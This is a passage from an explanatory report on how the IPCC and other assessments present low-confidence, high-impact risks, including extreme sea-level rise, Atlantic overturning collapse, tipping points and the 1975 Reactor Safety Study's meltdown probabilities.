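| Expert elicitation | 1.0 (0.7–1.6) | 1.8 (1.2–2.9) |
| All of them together (low confidence) | 0.9 (0.6–1.6) | 2.0 (1.0–4.8) |

The ranges in the last row come from the rows above it. For 2100, the low end is 0.6 metres, the lowest 17th percentile, which comes from the groups of models. The high end is 1.6 metres, the highest 83rd percentile, which comes from the elicitation. For 2150, the high end comes from the cliff model.

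In the table, the groups of models give at most about a 17 per cent chance of a rise above 1.0 metre by 2100. The cliff model and the elicitation both have a median of about 1.0 metre, so in each the chance is roughly one in two. A reader who gives the likely range of 0.6 to 1.0 metres a two-thirds chance of being right is assuming that the disputed processes will not matter this century. Kopp and colleagues specify that "likely" applies only to the processes the projection includes, and the low-confidence range has no likelihood word.

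The disputed processes make much less difference under low emissions. The likely range for 2100 is about 0.3 to 0.6 metres, and the elicitation raises the upper end only to 0.8 metres. The cliff model's range of 0.35 to 0.48 metres lies inside the likely range, probably because the air never becomes warm enough to break up many ice shelves.

The research needed for a low-confidence range existed only for the low and very high emissions pathways, so nobody could say where between them the danger begins. Kopp and colleagues note that current policies lead to emissions between the two. They call the lack of a low-confidence range there a notable limitation, because planners who think a middle pathway is most likely have only the medium-confidence figures to use.

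### Where the methods stop overlapping

By 2150 the cliff model's range lies entirely above that of the groups of models, and by 2300 it lies above the ranges from all the other methods. Under very high emissions, the cliff model gives a rise of 9.5 to 16.2 metres by 2300, while the other three methods used for that date together give 1.7 to 6.3 metres. One assumes that the ice sheets keep losing mass at a constant rate after 2100, another draws on published studies of the ice sheets in 2300, and the third is the elicitation.

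A probability box drawn around all four methods would run from 1.7 to 16.2 metres. It would correctly show how widely the methods disagree, but it would hide the gap between their ranges and make 8 metres look like a middling estimate, when 8 metres is outside the central range of every method. For 2300, the IPCC therefore shaded the range from the other methods and drew a dashed arrow up to the cliff model's 83rd percentile. Beside the arrow, the figure in the IPCC's *Summary for Policymakers* has the words "Sea level rise greater than 15m cannot be ruled out with high emissions".

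The authors stopped their year-by-year projections at 2150 partly because the cliff model has a large effect at much later dates. They had low confidence in every ice-sheet projection beyond 2150.

### The dashed curve

The same figure has a panel of sea-level curves to 2100, one for each emissions pathway. A dashed line above them, labelled "Low-likelihood, high-impact storyline, including ice sheet instability processes", follows the 83rd percentile of the low-confidence box under very high emissions. The panel measures sea level from 1900, which adds about 0.16 metres, so the line ends at nearly 1.8 metres. According to the caption, the line is not part of a likely range because confidence in these projections is low.

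The accompanying text, which government delegates approved line by line, states that under very high emissions, sea-level rise "approaching 2 m by 2100 and 5 m by 2150" cannot be ruled out because of deep uncertainty about ice-sheet processes. The 5 metres is the 83rd percentile for 2150 (4.8 metres), rounded up. The 2 metres is harder to trace because the text gives no percentile and the figure falls between the 83rd percentile for 2100 (1.6 metres) and the 95th (2.3 metres).

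The IPCC's projections of sea-level rise had not increased much since 2013. The top of the 2021 low-confidence range was 0.6 metres above the top of the likely range, which the authors called broadly consistent with the "several tenths of a meter" in the 2013 caveat. But a planner could now read the total from a line on the chart.

The word "storyline" on the label refers to a passage in the chapter that describes how such a rise could happen. In this storyline, strong warming breaks up the floating ice shelves earlier than projected. Marine ice sheet instability and marine ice cliff instability then begin abruptly in many parts of Antarctica, while Greenland loses ice faster than expected through both melting and flow. The main figures and tables don't include this sequence, so most people who see the curve will not see it. A coastal agency could use it to decide what to monitor, starting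 with the ice shelves.

The authors also put low-confidence values for very high emissions in the main tables and figures of the chapter and the Technical Summary. Another new figure showed when the sea would pass fixed levels between 0.5 and 2.0 metres. An engineer who knows the sea level at which a barrier fails can use this to estimate how long it will last. NASA and the IPCC built an online tool that gives both sets of projections for individual stretches of coast.

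### How the authors agreed on it

The anthropologist Jessica O'Reilly followed the sea-level authors throughout the writing of the 2021 report. In *The curve*, an ethnography of the dashed curve, O'Reilly and Oppenheimer (2024) state that the IPCC had never before let researchers observe its process. According to Princeton University's account of the study (Clase, *New Study Unveils the Human and Scientific Dimensions*), the researchers attended all four meetings of the lead authors, held 71 interviews with the 18 authors who led the chapter, and watched the sessions at which governments approved the report.

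The chapter's authors disagreed strongly about how to treat the recent work on West Antarctica, and outside reviewers also pressed them. O'Reilly explains that in ordinary research "everyone would wait for the dust to settle", but the IPCC had a deadline. The authors chose a storyline because it let them show a severe outcome without agreeing on its probability. They produced a detailed, annotated version of the figure for scientists and a simpler one for policymakers.

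O'Reilly and Oppenheimer conclude that assessment is "not formulaic" and that relations within a chapter team influence what its figures contain. The IPCC has increasingly formal procedures for designing figures but generally lets authors experiment. A different team working from the same papers might therefore have left out the dashed line. Oppenheimer has long been an IPCC author, and O'Reilly co-wrote the paper by Kopp and colleagues that defends the redesign, so their study gives a close view of how the decision came about but is not an independent judgment of its quality.

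### What "low likelihood" covers

The IPCC's low-likelihood, high-impact outcomes include those whose probability is "not well known", but the IPCC explains this only in a footnote to the summary. A main heading refers simply to "low-likelihood outcomes, such as ice sheet collapse".

According to Kopp and colleagues, the words in the footnote that matter for the dashed curve are "not well known". They add that very high emissions are improbable. The label thus covers two things that planners need to distinguish, an emissions pathway that most analysts think unlikely and a physical process whose probability is unknown.

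The coastal city's barrier, which pays for itself if the chance of a rise above 1.5 metres is more than 1 per cent, shows why. Under very high emissions, the higher of the two groups of ice models has a 95th percentile of about 1.6 metres, so it puts that chance at a little over 5 per cent. The elicitation puts it at at least 17 per cent. The city would build on either estimate. But if the city thinks there is only a one-in-ten chance of very high emissions, and ignores the risk on lower pathways, the ice models give a chance of about 0.5 per cent, too low to justify the barrier, while the elicitation gives at least 1.7 per cent, which is enough. The decision again depends on the disputed ice processes, and also on a probability for emissions that the IPCC did not supply.

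### Should planners act on a disputed model?

The most developed criticism is about how planners use low-confidence numbers, rather than how the IPCC displays them. In *Sea-level projections, adaptation planning, and actionable science* (2025), Lipscomb, Behar and Morrison argue that planners should spend money on the basis of a scientific claim only when several independent lines of good evidence support it with at least medium confidence. David Behar works for San Francisco's public utilities commission, and Monica Ainhorn Morrison works at a US climate research centre with William Lipscomb, who models ice sheets.

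Their main example is the 2016 *Nature* paper by DeConto and David Pollard that made cliff collapse famous. In its simulations, Antarctica alone raised the sea by more than a metre by 2100 and more than 15 metres by 2500. DeConto and Pollard wanted to explain why the sea stood 5 to 20 metres higher about three million years ago, when temperatures were up to 3 °C above today's. Their model lost ice fast enough only when meltwater split the ice shelves and the exposed cliffs then collapsed. The paper drew more media attention than any other climate paper that year, and news coverage treated it as overturning the consensus. Within months Boston had adopted 3.2 metres as its maximum possible rise by 2100.

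Lipscomb and colleagues want such findings reported. They approve of the IPCC's separation of medium-confidence from low-confidence projections and wish US agencies had done the same. They accept using low-confidence numbers to test how a plan would cope, but object to using them to decide what to build. In their example, engineers design a levee for a sea-level rise of 1.0 metre, with the option of raising it later for 1.5 metres. A new, unconfirmed paper then puts the possible rise at 3 metres. If preparing for 3 metres costs about the same as preparing for 1.5, the engineers may as well change the contingency plan. If it means buying much more land now, they should wait.

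The example leaves out the risk of waiting. The proposed rule works well for a claim that later weakens, as this one did, but it would have served planners badly in the 1990s, when the evidence that West Antarctic glaciers were thinning was new and conflicted with the models. The option to raise the levee protects the engineers from a mistake in either direction, but it isn't always cheap or available.

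One disputed model, the cliff model, shapes the IPCC's upper figures for 2150 and 2300, as critics complain, but not for 2100. Without it, the low-confidence range for 2100 would still have been 0.6 to 1.6 metres, because the top of that range came from the elicitation. The top of the 2150 range would have fallen from 4.8 to 2.9 metres. For this century, the reliability of the elicitation therefore matters more than that of the cliff model. Lipscomb and colleagues report that the IPCC gave the elicitation low confidence because nobody knew how many of the experts had allowed for processes such as cliff collapse.

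### Testing the cliffs

Nobody has seen marine ice cliff instability in nature. The ice scientist Jeremy Bassis calls it a controversial hypothesis and says that models represent it with adjustable numbers, many of which observations leave uncertain. Researchers have therefore tested it mainly with other models, and the results since 2021 have mostly weakened the case for a collapse this century.

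DeConto's team revised its projection in 2021, and the IPCC used the newer version. The team had changed how the model treats the warming of the air, which delayed the break-up of the ice shelves. Antarctica's projected contribution to sea-level rise by 2100 fell to half a metre or less, even with cliff collapse included. In the same year, Bassis and other researchers published a model of how ice breaks, in which cliffs failed catastrophically only for a limited range of ice shapes.

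The most direct test of cliff instability concerned Thwaites Glacier, a very wide outlet of the West Antarctic ice sheet that rests on a bed sloping down inland. In 2024 Mathieu Morlighem and other researchers put a more physically based rule for cliff failure into three ice-sheet models. They removed the floating ice in the simulations, and in further runs they forced the glacier's edge to retreat for several decades to expose taller cliffs. The ice behind the cliffs then flowed faster and thinned, which lowered the cliffs and made them more stable. Lipscomb and colleagues take the results to mean that West Antarctica is not vulnerable to cliff instability before 2100 but remains vulnerable to marine ice sheet instability in the longer term.

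The three models' result is stronger evidence than a single model's but weaker than an observation, because the models share a rule for cliff failure and can share its errors. The result also depends on how fast real ice thins compared with how fast it breaks.

Roderik van de Wal and other researchers approached the question from the other end in 2022, by asking how high the sea could plausibly rise by 2100 with 5 °C of warming. They added up high-end values for each source:

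0.36 (seawater expansion) + 0.27 (glaciers) + 0.29 (Greenland) + 0.59 (Antarctica) + 0.04 (water on land) = 1.55 metres

The sum assumes that every source reaches its high end together. If the sources vary independently, the total is 1.27 metres. Their argument depends partly on the judgement that the large ice shelves will probably survive this century.

This ceiling conflicts with the IPCC's elicitation-based estimate for very high emissions, which gives a 17 per cent chance of a rise above 1.6 metres, a rise van de Wal's team thinks physically implausible. The experts answered in 2018, before the cliff model's revision and the Thwaites tests, and some might answer differently now. Repeating the workshops would show how much of the upper tail came from a mechanism that has since lost support.

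### What planners did with the numbers

US federal agencies had published a set of sea-level scenarios in 2017, ranging from 0.3 to 2.5 metres of rise by 2100. The 2.5 metres came mainly from a 2014 study led by Kopp, which put the chance of a rise above 2.45 metres at 0.1 per cent. Kopp's team obtained that figure by fitting a log-normal curve to the IPCC's 2013 results and to Bamber and Aspinall's elicitation for Antarctica. A 0.1 per cent chance corresponds to the 99.9th percentile, but the experts gave values only up to the 95th. The agencies cited the 2016 cliff study as a reason to think the true chance might be higher.

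In 2022 the agencies cut the top scenario to 2.0 metres based on the IPCC's new assessment, calling the old one "less plausible". The federal scenarios are fixed levels for comparing strategies, and the agencies give their probabilities only as background. For example, they give the sea about an even chance of rising more than 0.5 metres by 2100 if warming reaches 2 °C. Lipscomb and colleagues object that even the 2.0-metre scenario relies heavily on low-confidence science, and that the agencies did not show how much of the 1.5-metre scenario relies on it.

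California's high-end figure changed much more than the federal one. The table gives the highest sea-level rise by 2100 in three sets of guidance. California's figures are for its own coast, and the 2018 value for San Francisco includes regional effects. The other figures are global averages.

| Guidance | Before 2016 | 2016–2020 | Since 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal scenarios | 2.0 m | 2.5 m | 2.0 m |
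| California | 1.4 m | 3.1 m | 2.0 m |
| New Zealand | not given | 1.05 m | 1.1 m |

Lipscomb and colleagues call California's experience "whiplash" and calculate that their rule would have moved the state's figure only from 1.4 to about 1.5 metres over the same years. New Zealand avoided the problem by taking the main high-end scenario in its 2024 guidance from the IPCC's medium-confidence projections. It uses the low-confidence projections only for further tests of long-lived coastal development and of plans to move communities inland.

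The differences go well beyond these three places. A global survey of more than 250 jurisdictions by Hirschfeld and other researchers (2023) found that planners used widely varying projections based on the same science. Boston's 3.2 metres was the highest figure. A single survey cannot show whether practice improved after the IPCC's redesign.

### Has the redesign worked?

In 2023, Kopp and colleagues proposed judging the redesign by whether later regional assessments interpret the likely range correctly and consider outcomes well above it. They did not yet have evidence that it had succeeded or failed.

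Some users have since kept the low-confidence outcomes distinct from the likely ranges. The Hong Kong Observatory plots the low-confidence scenario beside the five ordinary ones. It explains that the likely ranges have at least a 66 per cent probability, and labels the low-confidence bar as a percentile range without calling it likely, which is almost exactly what the IPCC intended. New Zealand's guidance also keeps both sets of numbers and the distinction between them. The IPCC itself carried the dashed line into its 2023 Synthesis Report.

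The clearest failure came from within the United Nations. In August 2024 the UN secretariat published a technical brief saying that a growing number of studies had raised alarm that sea-level rise could be much larger, and come sooner, than the IPCC had assessed. Kopp, Drijfhout and colleagues (2024), in *UN sea-level report misinterprets already-stark IPCC assessment*, replied that the brief misunderstood the IPCC's presentation and gave an unbalanced account of the newer research. The 17 signatories include people who wrote the IPCC's sea-level assessments, so they were defending their own work. Still, the IPCC had already published a low-confidence range reaching 1.6 metres by 2100 and a 95th percentile of 2.3 metres. If the secretariat's specialists compared new studies with the likely range alone, they repeated the mistake that the dashed line was supposed to prevent.

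The redesign also left some planners without a number they wanted. The IPCC gave only likely ranges for sea level, because the disputed processes made probabilities outside those ranges too hard to estimate. An engineer looking for a 1-in-20 margin therefore found two 95th percentiles, 1.6 metres at medium confidence and 2.3 metres at low confidence, and no advice on choosing between them. Horton and Grandey have since combined the two kinds of projection into a single distribution, with a 95th percentile of 1.9 metres under high emissions. This is easier to use, but it required deciding how much weight to give each kind of projection, which the IPCC had declined to do.

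The IPCC will have to decide whether to keep the dashed curve in its next physical-science report, and the case for a very rapid sea-level rise before 2100 is weaker than it was in 2021. ICCI's *Without Emissions Cuts, A Real Risk of Extreme Sea-level Rise by 2100*, an advocacy group's summary of an April 2026 paper, urges the IPCC to keep showing extreme levels, especially in the Summary for Policymakers. The IPCC co-sponsored a workshop on the subject, whose proceedings, WCRP's *Earth System High Impact Events, Tipping Points and Their Consequences* (2026), came out in July with a notice that the panel had neither reviewed nor endorsed them.

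## Do climate assessments still understate the worst outcomes?

The 2021 redesign concerned sea level, and critics say the IPCC still plays down other severe outcomes. The Atlantic overturning circulation is a good test of this criticism, because researchers asked specialists 20 years ago how likely it was to collapse. The circulation carries warm water north, where it cools, sinks and returns south at depth. Climate models suggest that a shutdown would cool the North Atlantic region by several degrees and raise sea level there by up to a metre.

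### What the IPCC has said about a collapse

| Report | Collapse before 2100 | Collapse later |
|---|---|---|
| 2007 | Very unlikely | No confident assessment possible |
| 2013 | Very unlikely | Not excluded under large, sustained warming |
| 2019 | Very unlikely (medium confidence) | By 2300, as likely as not under high emissions, very unlikely under lower ones |
| 2021 | Medium confidence that no abrupt collapse will happen | No likelihood in the Summary for Policymakers |

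In 2007 the judgement rested mainly on climate models. The IPCC (2007) reported that the circulation slowed by an average of 25 per cent across the simulations by the end of the century and collapsed in none of them. The IPCC's impacts working group called a shutdown before 2100 "unlikely", a weaker judgement on the panel's own scale.

The IPCC's 2021 report kept the reassuring tone but dropped the likelihood term, so readers can no longer put an upper limit on the probability. This follows the IPCC's guidance for authors, but readers may take "medium confidence" that something will not happen as a sign that the risk is low.

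### What the specialists thought

Zickfeld, Levermann and colleagues (2007), in *Expert judgements on the response of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation to climate change*, interviewed the 12 scientists whose disagreement Morgan later used as an argument against averaging. Each interview, held in the summer of 2004, lasted five to seven hours. Eight of the scientists saw a clear chance that the circulation would collapse at 4 °C of warming. This seems to contradict the IPCC's models, which showed no collapse.

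The gap is smaller than it looks, because those eight experts were estimating the chance that warming would *trigger* a collapse, which might not happen until much later. The interviewers also asked how strong the circulation would be in 2100, and counted a loss of more than 90 per cent as a collapse. Even with carbon dioxide at four times its pre-industrial level, only three experts gave a collapse by then more than a 5 per cent chance. Four did so for 2200 and beyond, and two of them thought a permanent collapse the most likely result. Most of the panel's estimates for this century were therefore consistent with the IPCC's "very unlikely".

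The experts had much less faith in the models behind it. On a scale from 1 (poor) to 5 (very good), they gave the models an average of 1.4 for representing fresh water from glaciers and 1.2 for predicting changes in ice sheets and glaciers. Fresh water makes the northern surface water lighter, so it sinks less readily. The model comparisons available at the time left out meltwater from Greenland.

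For *Imprecise probability assessment of tipping points in the climate system* (2009), Kriegler, Hall and colleagues surveyed a larger group in 2005 and 2006. A tipping point is a threshold beyond which a small extra push produces a disproportionate change. The survey covered five possible tipping points: the overturning circulation, the Greenland and West Antarctic ice sheets, the Amazon rainforest and El Niño. Each expert gave a lower and an upper probability instead of a single number. These work like buying and selling prices for a ticket that pays one dollar if the event happens. Someone who would buy the ticket for at most 10 cents and sell it for no less than 60 has a range of 0.1 to 0.6. Someone with no idea would not trade at any price, and has a range of 0 to 1.

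A third of the experts' ranges covered at least half of the scale. But most experts thought the chance of triggering a reorganisation of the overturning was below one in ten if warming stayed less than 2 °C above the level of 2000. For warming of more than 4 °C, most put even their lower bound at one in ten or higher.

Kriegler and colleagues then calculated the chance of triggering at least one of the five changes. They let the experts' weights vary between zero and double the average and took the combination that gave the lowest lower bound, which was 16 per cent for warming of 2 to 4 °C and 56 per cent for more than 4 °C. With equal weights, the lower bounds were 36 and 69 per cent. The upper bounds were close to 100 per cent and therefore uninformative.

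If five independent events each have a 10 per cent chance, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 per cent. An assessment can therefore correctly rate every outcome as very unlikely and still give readers the wrong idea of their overall risk.

The 43 people who gave probabilities were volunteers, and scientists who worry about tipping points may have been more willing to volunteer. Five of the 12 scientists interviewed in 2004 also took part, so the two studies are not independent. Kriegler and colleagues also found that their experts broadly supported the IPCC's 2001 judgement that the risk of such large-scale changes would be high above 4 °C.

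### The open letter and the newer models

In October 2024, 44 climate scientists told the Nordic Council of Ministers in a letter that research had greatly underestimated the risk of a major change in the Atlantic circulation. They did not find the IPCC's medium confidence reassuring, and pointed out that a collapse triggered this century might play out fully only in the next. One of them, Stefan Rahmstorf, had co-authored the 2004 elicitation and been interviewed for it. The signatories gave no probability, and their number doesn't show how many specialists would have declined to sign.

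Some of the alarm about the Atlantic overturning circulation came from a 2023 study by Peter and Susanne Ditlevsen, who extrapolated from fluctuations in sea-surface temperature and estimated that the circulation would collapse between 2025 and 2095. Their method assumes that the surface record is a good stand-in for the circulation and that the trend towards instability will continue.

The best evidence on the other side is a February 2025 study in *Nature*. Jonathan Baker and other researchers examined 34 climate models under extreme conditions, either quadrupled carbon dioxide or a large influx of fresh water into the North Atlantic. The Atlantic circulation weakened but never stopped completely. Winds over the Southern Ocean keep drawing deep water to the surface, and an equal amount has to sink somewhere else. If the sinking in the Atlantic stopped, the Pacific would have to replace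 it, and in the models the sinking there was too weak to do so. In 2004, only one of the 12 experts had considered those southern winds a key driver of the present circulation.

That August, Sybren Drijfhout, Rahmstorf and others published an analysis of simulations that continue beyond 2100. Under very high emissions, the overturning eventually fell below 6 million cubic metres per second in every model, compared with the 14 to 18 million that the 2004 panel estimated for the present. It also fell that low in some models under intermediate and low emissions. In each case, the deep mixing of water in the northern seas had already collapsed around the middle of this century.

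These two results conflict less than they seem. Baker's team counted a weak remnant of the circulation as survival, while Drijfhout's counted a weak and shallow one as a shutdown, and north-western Europe would lose much of the heat it gets from the ocean in either case. Both relied on models that mostly omit Greenland's meltwater. The IPCC's statement about the years before 2100 therefore remains defensible, but its weakness is the cut-off date. In 2019 the IPCC told governments that a collapse by 2300 was as likely as not under high emissions, and the 2021 summary included no equivalent statement.

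### Who studies a world above 3 °C?

Another criticism is that the IPCC pays too little attention to high temperatures. Florian Jehn and colleagues searched IPCC reports published up to April 2022 for every mention of a temperature. The first four assessments gave roughly equal space to warming above and below 2 °C. In the sixth, only 14 per cent of mentions were above 2 °C, and 1.5 °C alone accounted for 49 per cent. Leaving out the special report on 1.5 °C lowered that share only to 45 per cent. The researchers also checked a sample by hand and found that most mentions above 4 °C referred to something other than global warming, such as local temperatures, so the reports covered warming above 4 °C even less than the counts suggest.

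A weakness of the counts is that authors mention 1.5 and 2 °C whenever they discuss policy, whatever the underlying research examined, because the Paris Agreement made those temperatures official goals.

*Climate Endgame* (Kemp, Xu and colleagues, 2022) used these counts, which Luke Kemp had co-written, to argue that climate catastrophe is a "dangerously underexplored topic". It uses warming of 3 °C or more by 2100 as a marker for extreme climate change, and defines a global catastrophe as the loss of a quarter of the world's population together with severe disruption of systems such as food supply.

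Kemp and colleagues' main criticism concerns chains of failure more than temperature. A cyclone that destroys the power grid leaves people exposed to the next heatwave, and a failed harvest can lead to export bans, unrest or war. Researchers usually study these hazards one at a time. A review that Kemp and colleagues cite found that only 9 per cent of 2,143 papers on climate and health discussed more extreme effects or systemic risks such as famine and conflict in any depth. Kemp and colleagues propose "integrated catastrophe assessments", in which researchers would combine expert elicitation with maps of how one crisis leads to another, and stress-test complex economic models against a standard set of disasters. They also want an IPCC special report on catastrophic climate change, a subject that none of the 14 special reports published by then had covered.

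Burgess, Pielke and Ritchie agreed in *Catastrophic climate risks should be neither understated nor overstated* that catastrophic outcomes deserve study, but denied that scientists neglect them. They counted mentions of emission scenarios instead of temperatures, and found that the two highest-emission pathways made up roughly half of all scenario mentions in the IPCC's last two impacts reports. They say researchers now widely consider those pathways implausible. Pielke also disputed the claim that the world is on track for as much as 3.9 °C of warming by 2100 in a longer post, *Are we focusing too little on a climate apocalypse?*

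Kemp, Xu and colleagues replied that a scenario describes only emissions, which could lead to a range of temperatures. A paper can use the highest emissions pathway to estimate crop yields in 2050 without examining a catastrophe. This is a fair objection to the scenario count, but it applies equally to the temperature count, since a chapter could mention 4 °C more often without giving readers more information about famine.

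Kemp and colleagues give a range of 2.1 to 3.9 °C of warming for the current trajectory, and Burgess and colleagues give 2.1 to 3.5 °C for the pathway they regard as a plausible high end. Both ranges include 3 °C, so the dispute is mainly over what a world at 3 °C would be like. Burgess and colleagues cite projected economic losses of about 2 to 15 per cent of global output in 2100, and expect income per person to more than double in most countries even under a pessimistic outlook. But the economic models that Kemp and colleagues discuss leave out mass mortality and cascading crises, so moderate losses in such models don't rule out the outcomes that Kemp and colleagues want investigated. There is a strong case for studying those outcomes but not for predicting them, because nobody has shown that they are likely at 3 °C.

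Burgess and colleagues also warn that exaggeration does harm. They cite the overpopulation scares of the 1960s and 1970s, which contributed to forced sterilisation and to China's one-child policy, and a survey in which 45 per cent of young people said that thoughts of climate change affected their daily lives. These harms are real, but the population forecasters erred by confidently predicting disaster, which an assessment does not do when it reports that a probability is poorly known.

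Another respondent, Ilan Kelman, pointed to earlier work on the subject. In *Reply to Kelman*, Kemp, Xu and colleagues accepted that new research should build on it.

### Erring on the side of least drama

Kemp and colleagues attribute the neglect partly to a habit of caution, which Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues named "erring on the side of least drama" in *Climate change prediction* (2013). They argue that scientists prize restraint and scepticism, and so demand stronger evidence for an alarming conclusion than for a mild one. A scientist who over-predicts may lose the respect of colleagues, while one who under-predicts seldom faces any penalty.

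In February 1992, NASA scientists warned that an ozone hole might open over the Arctic that spring. The late winter was warmer than expected, no hole formed, and newspapers accused the agency of crying wolf. A spokesman said NASA would not issue another press release until it had "a complete story to tell". An Arctic hole comparable to those of some Antarctic years did open in 2011. Jonathan Shanklin, who helped discover the Antarctic ozone hole, said that climate scientists' best guesses for many future changes had been worse than the figures in the IPCC's reports.

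To see whether such caution had affected the projections, Brysse and colleagues reviewed earlier studies that compared IPCC projections with later events.

| Projection | What the studies found |
|---|---|
| Warming and sea level, 1990 report | Both came in below the projections |
| Warming, reports from 1995 on | Broadly as projected |
| Sea level, 2001 report | Rose more than 50 per cent faster |
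| Arctic summer sea ice, 2007 report | Shrank faster than in any of the models |
| Stronger hurricanes, 2007 report | The IPCC was slightly more forceful than a later expert panel |

"Climate Change Prediction: Erring on the Side of Least Drama?" (2013) concluded that the IPCC had tended to underestimate key aspects of climate change. The evidence for this is reasonably good for ice and sea level and weak for everything else. The IPCC's central projection, of warming, was roughly right for the years after 1990. The paper relied on a few studies, which examined many of the same measurements and ended at a time that favoured its conclusion. Arctic sea ice set a record low in 2012, just before the paper appeared, and no summer from 2013 to 2025 broke it.

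Comparisons of past projections with the temperature record are also evidence against a general bias. In 2020 Zeke Hausfather and other researchers tested 17 projections made since 1970 and found that 10 matched the observed warming, or 14 after adjusting for differences between assumed and actual emissions. In a Science Feedback review of a newspaper article that claimed scientists had badly underestimated the pace of change, Alexis Berg of Harvard University wrote that scientists' projections had been broadly consistent since at least the 1980s.

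Where the IPCC did underestimate, it may have done so for reasons other than timidity. Frozen ground in the Arctic holds about 1,670 billion tonnes of carbon, more than twice as much as the atmosphere, and IPCC projections up to 2007 made no allowance for its release as the ground thaws. Modellers can omit a process because they do not know how to represent it, and this leads to underestimates just as excessive caution does. *The use of decision making under deep uncertainty in the IPCC* offers a third explanation, that advisers have an incentive to sound surer than they are if policy has to start from an agreed prediction.

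If authors are habitually cautious, the risks they publish should be lower than the ones they privately believe. Shanklin's remark is evidence of such a gap, but he was one ozone scientist talking about other people's work. The IPCC could test for the gap by asking each author for anonymous probabilities before a chapter team starts drafting. The record on the Atlantic circulation only partly supports the idea that assessments understate the worst outcomes, because the 2021 report withdrew a reassuring likelihood that earlier authors had given three times.

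### Plans for the seventh assessment

The special report that Kemp and colleagues wanted will not appear in this cycle, because governments chose climate change and cities as the only special-report topic. But in early 2025 they approved an outline for the next physical-science report that includes a chapter on abrupt changes, low-likelihood, high-impact events and critical thresholds, including tipping points.

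Earlier reports scattered this material among chapters on oceans, ice and the carbon cycle, as the 2007 report did with its evidence on ice sheets. With a separate chapter, one team can now consider the combined odds that Kriegler's survey tried to estimate, and how one change might set off another. 10 New Insights in Climate Science's *High-impact risks from climate tipping elements* gives the example of meltwater from Greenland slowing the Atlantic circulation, and cites research suggesting that such links could trigger these shifts at lower temperatures than expected. But a separate chapter may also lead the scientists who write the main projections to report only their likely ranges and leave the extremes to their colleagues.

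The chapter's coverage of the worst case will depend partly on people outside the IPCC. When news reports attributed a paper on new emissions scenarios to the panel, the IPCC explained that the paper came from researchers coordinated by the World Climate Research Programme and that the panel owns no scenarios. The paper treats the very high emissions of the old top pathway as no longer plausible. If modellers stop running that pathway, the next report will have fewer simulations of extreme warming to assess, although lower emissions could still cause such warming if the climate responds strongly.

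Researchers also disagree about the term "tipping points". In December 2024 Robert Kopp, Michael Oppenheimer and others argued in *Nature Climate Change* that it oversimplifies very different processes and conveys urgency without giving people a useful basis for action. They also think it encourages readers to mistake policy targets such as 1.5 °C for physical thresholds. They would prefer scientists to describe each process in specific terms.

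Timothy Lenton, who co-wrote *Climate Endgame*, has led the reports that do most to promote the term "tipping point". The 2025 edition concluded that warm-water coral reefs were already passing theirs. Supporters value the term because it alerts people to self-reinforcing changes that are hard to undo, which a smooth curve of rising damage does not show.

The critics are right that the label "tipping point" covers very different changes. 10 New Insights in Climate Science estimates that the transition takes centuries to millennia for ice sheets, decades to centuries for ocean currents, and years to decades where people are clearing a forest. It adds that climate change alone will most likely not destroy the whole Amazon rainforest. One warning covering all of these would be of little use to planners in Norway or Brazil. Evidence on how the public responds to frightening messages is mixed,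 even across meta-analyses, so it does not settle the dispute for either side. Assessment authors could avoid most of the argument about the Atlantic circulation by stating how much weakening they count as a collapse, and by giving their judgement for 2300 as well as for 2100.

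## What happened when other assessments put numbers on disputed catastrophes?

The IPCC has mostly declined to publish probabilities for catastrophes that have never happened, but the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) did so in October 1975. Its *Reactor Safety Study* estimated how often the core of a nuclear reactor would melt and how many people would die. Commercial reactors of the type it covered had run for a combined total of about 200 years without melting any fuel, so the analysts had to calculate the chance of a meltdown instead of counting accidents.

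Officials had previously described the danger of nuclear accidents mostly in words. The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* recounts that a government laboratory estimated in 1957 that a severe accident could kill 3,400 people. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, polled experts and called the chance of such an accident "exceedingly low", in the range of one in a million per reactor per year. It admitted that nobody would ever know the exact figure.

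According to *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011), a short official history by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), officials at the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) wanted to convince the public that accidents were very unlikely but lacked the data and methods to prove it. In 1972 they commissioned a study under Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The NRC took over the study in January 1975, when it replaced the AEC as regulator.

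### From pumps and valves to a meltdown

Rasmussen's team combined two kinds of diagram. An event tree starts with a failure, such as a broken cooling pipe, and follows what happens as each safety system works or fails. A fault tree works backwards from the failure of one system to the broken parts and human errors that could cause it. Engineers had records of how often pumps and valves failed, so they could estimate the chance of a meltdown from events that had happened many times.

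As an invented example, suppose that a reactor's cooling pipe breaks once in 1,000 reactor-years and that each of two emergency pumps fails to start one time in 100. If the pumps fail independently, both fail one time in 10,000, and the core melts once in 10 million reactor-years. Now suppose that, one time in 1,000, a single maintenance mistake disables both pumps. The chance that both fail rises from 0.0001 to about 0.0011, which makes a meltdown about 11 times as likely. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. Ice-sheet experts saw links between melting and ice flow, which raised the upper tail of their estimates in the same way.

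The study's executive summary gave these results for early deaths, meaning those within about a year of an accident.

| Event | Chance per reactor per year | Chance per year with 100 reactors |
|---|---|---|
| Core melt | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 200 |
| 10 or more early deaths | 1 in 3 million | 1 in 30,000 |
| 100 or more early deaths | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1,000 or more early deaths | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 1 million |

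The most likely core melt would kill nobody, and the worst accident calculated would kill 3,300 people soon afterwards. According to notes under the charts, the probabilities could be wrong by a factor of about five in either direction. According to the summary, 100 reactors were as likely to kill 1,000 people as a meteor striking a US population centre.

The meteor comparison left out cancers. A table in the summary showed that an accident with a one-in-a-million chance per reactor per year would cause about 170 extra cancers a year, mostly over a few decades, or several thousand in total. An accident with more than 1,000 eventual victims was therefore about 100 times more likely than the comparison suggested. The study team explained that it had no figures for delayed deaths from other kinds of accident, which was a reason to use the comparison cautiously.

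### The 1978 review

Congressman Morris Udall, who chaired the House interior committee, wrote to the NRC with misgivings about the study, particularly its executive summary. In 1977 the NRC appointed seven reviewers, including past critics and defenders of the study, under the physicist Harold Lewis. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) could not tell whether the published probabilities were too high or too low, but they were sure that the error bounds were "greatly understated".

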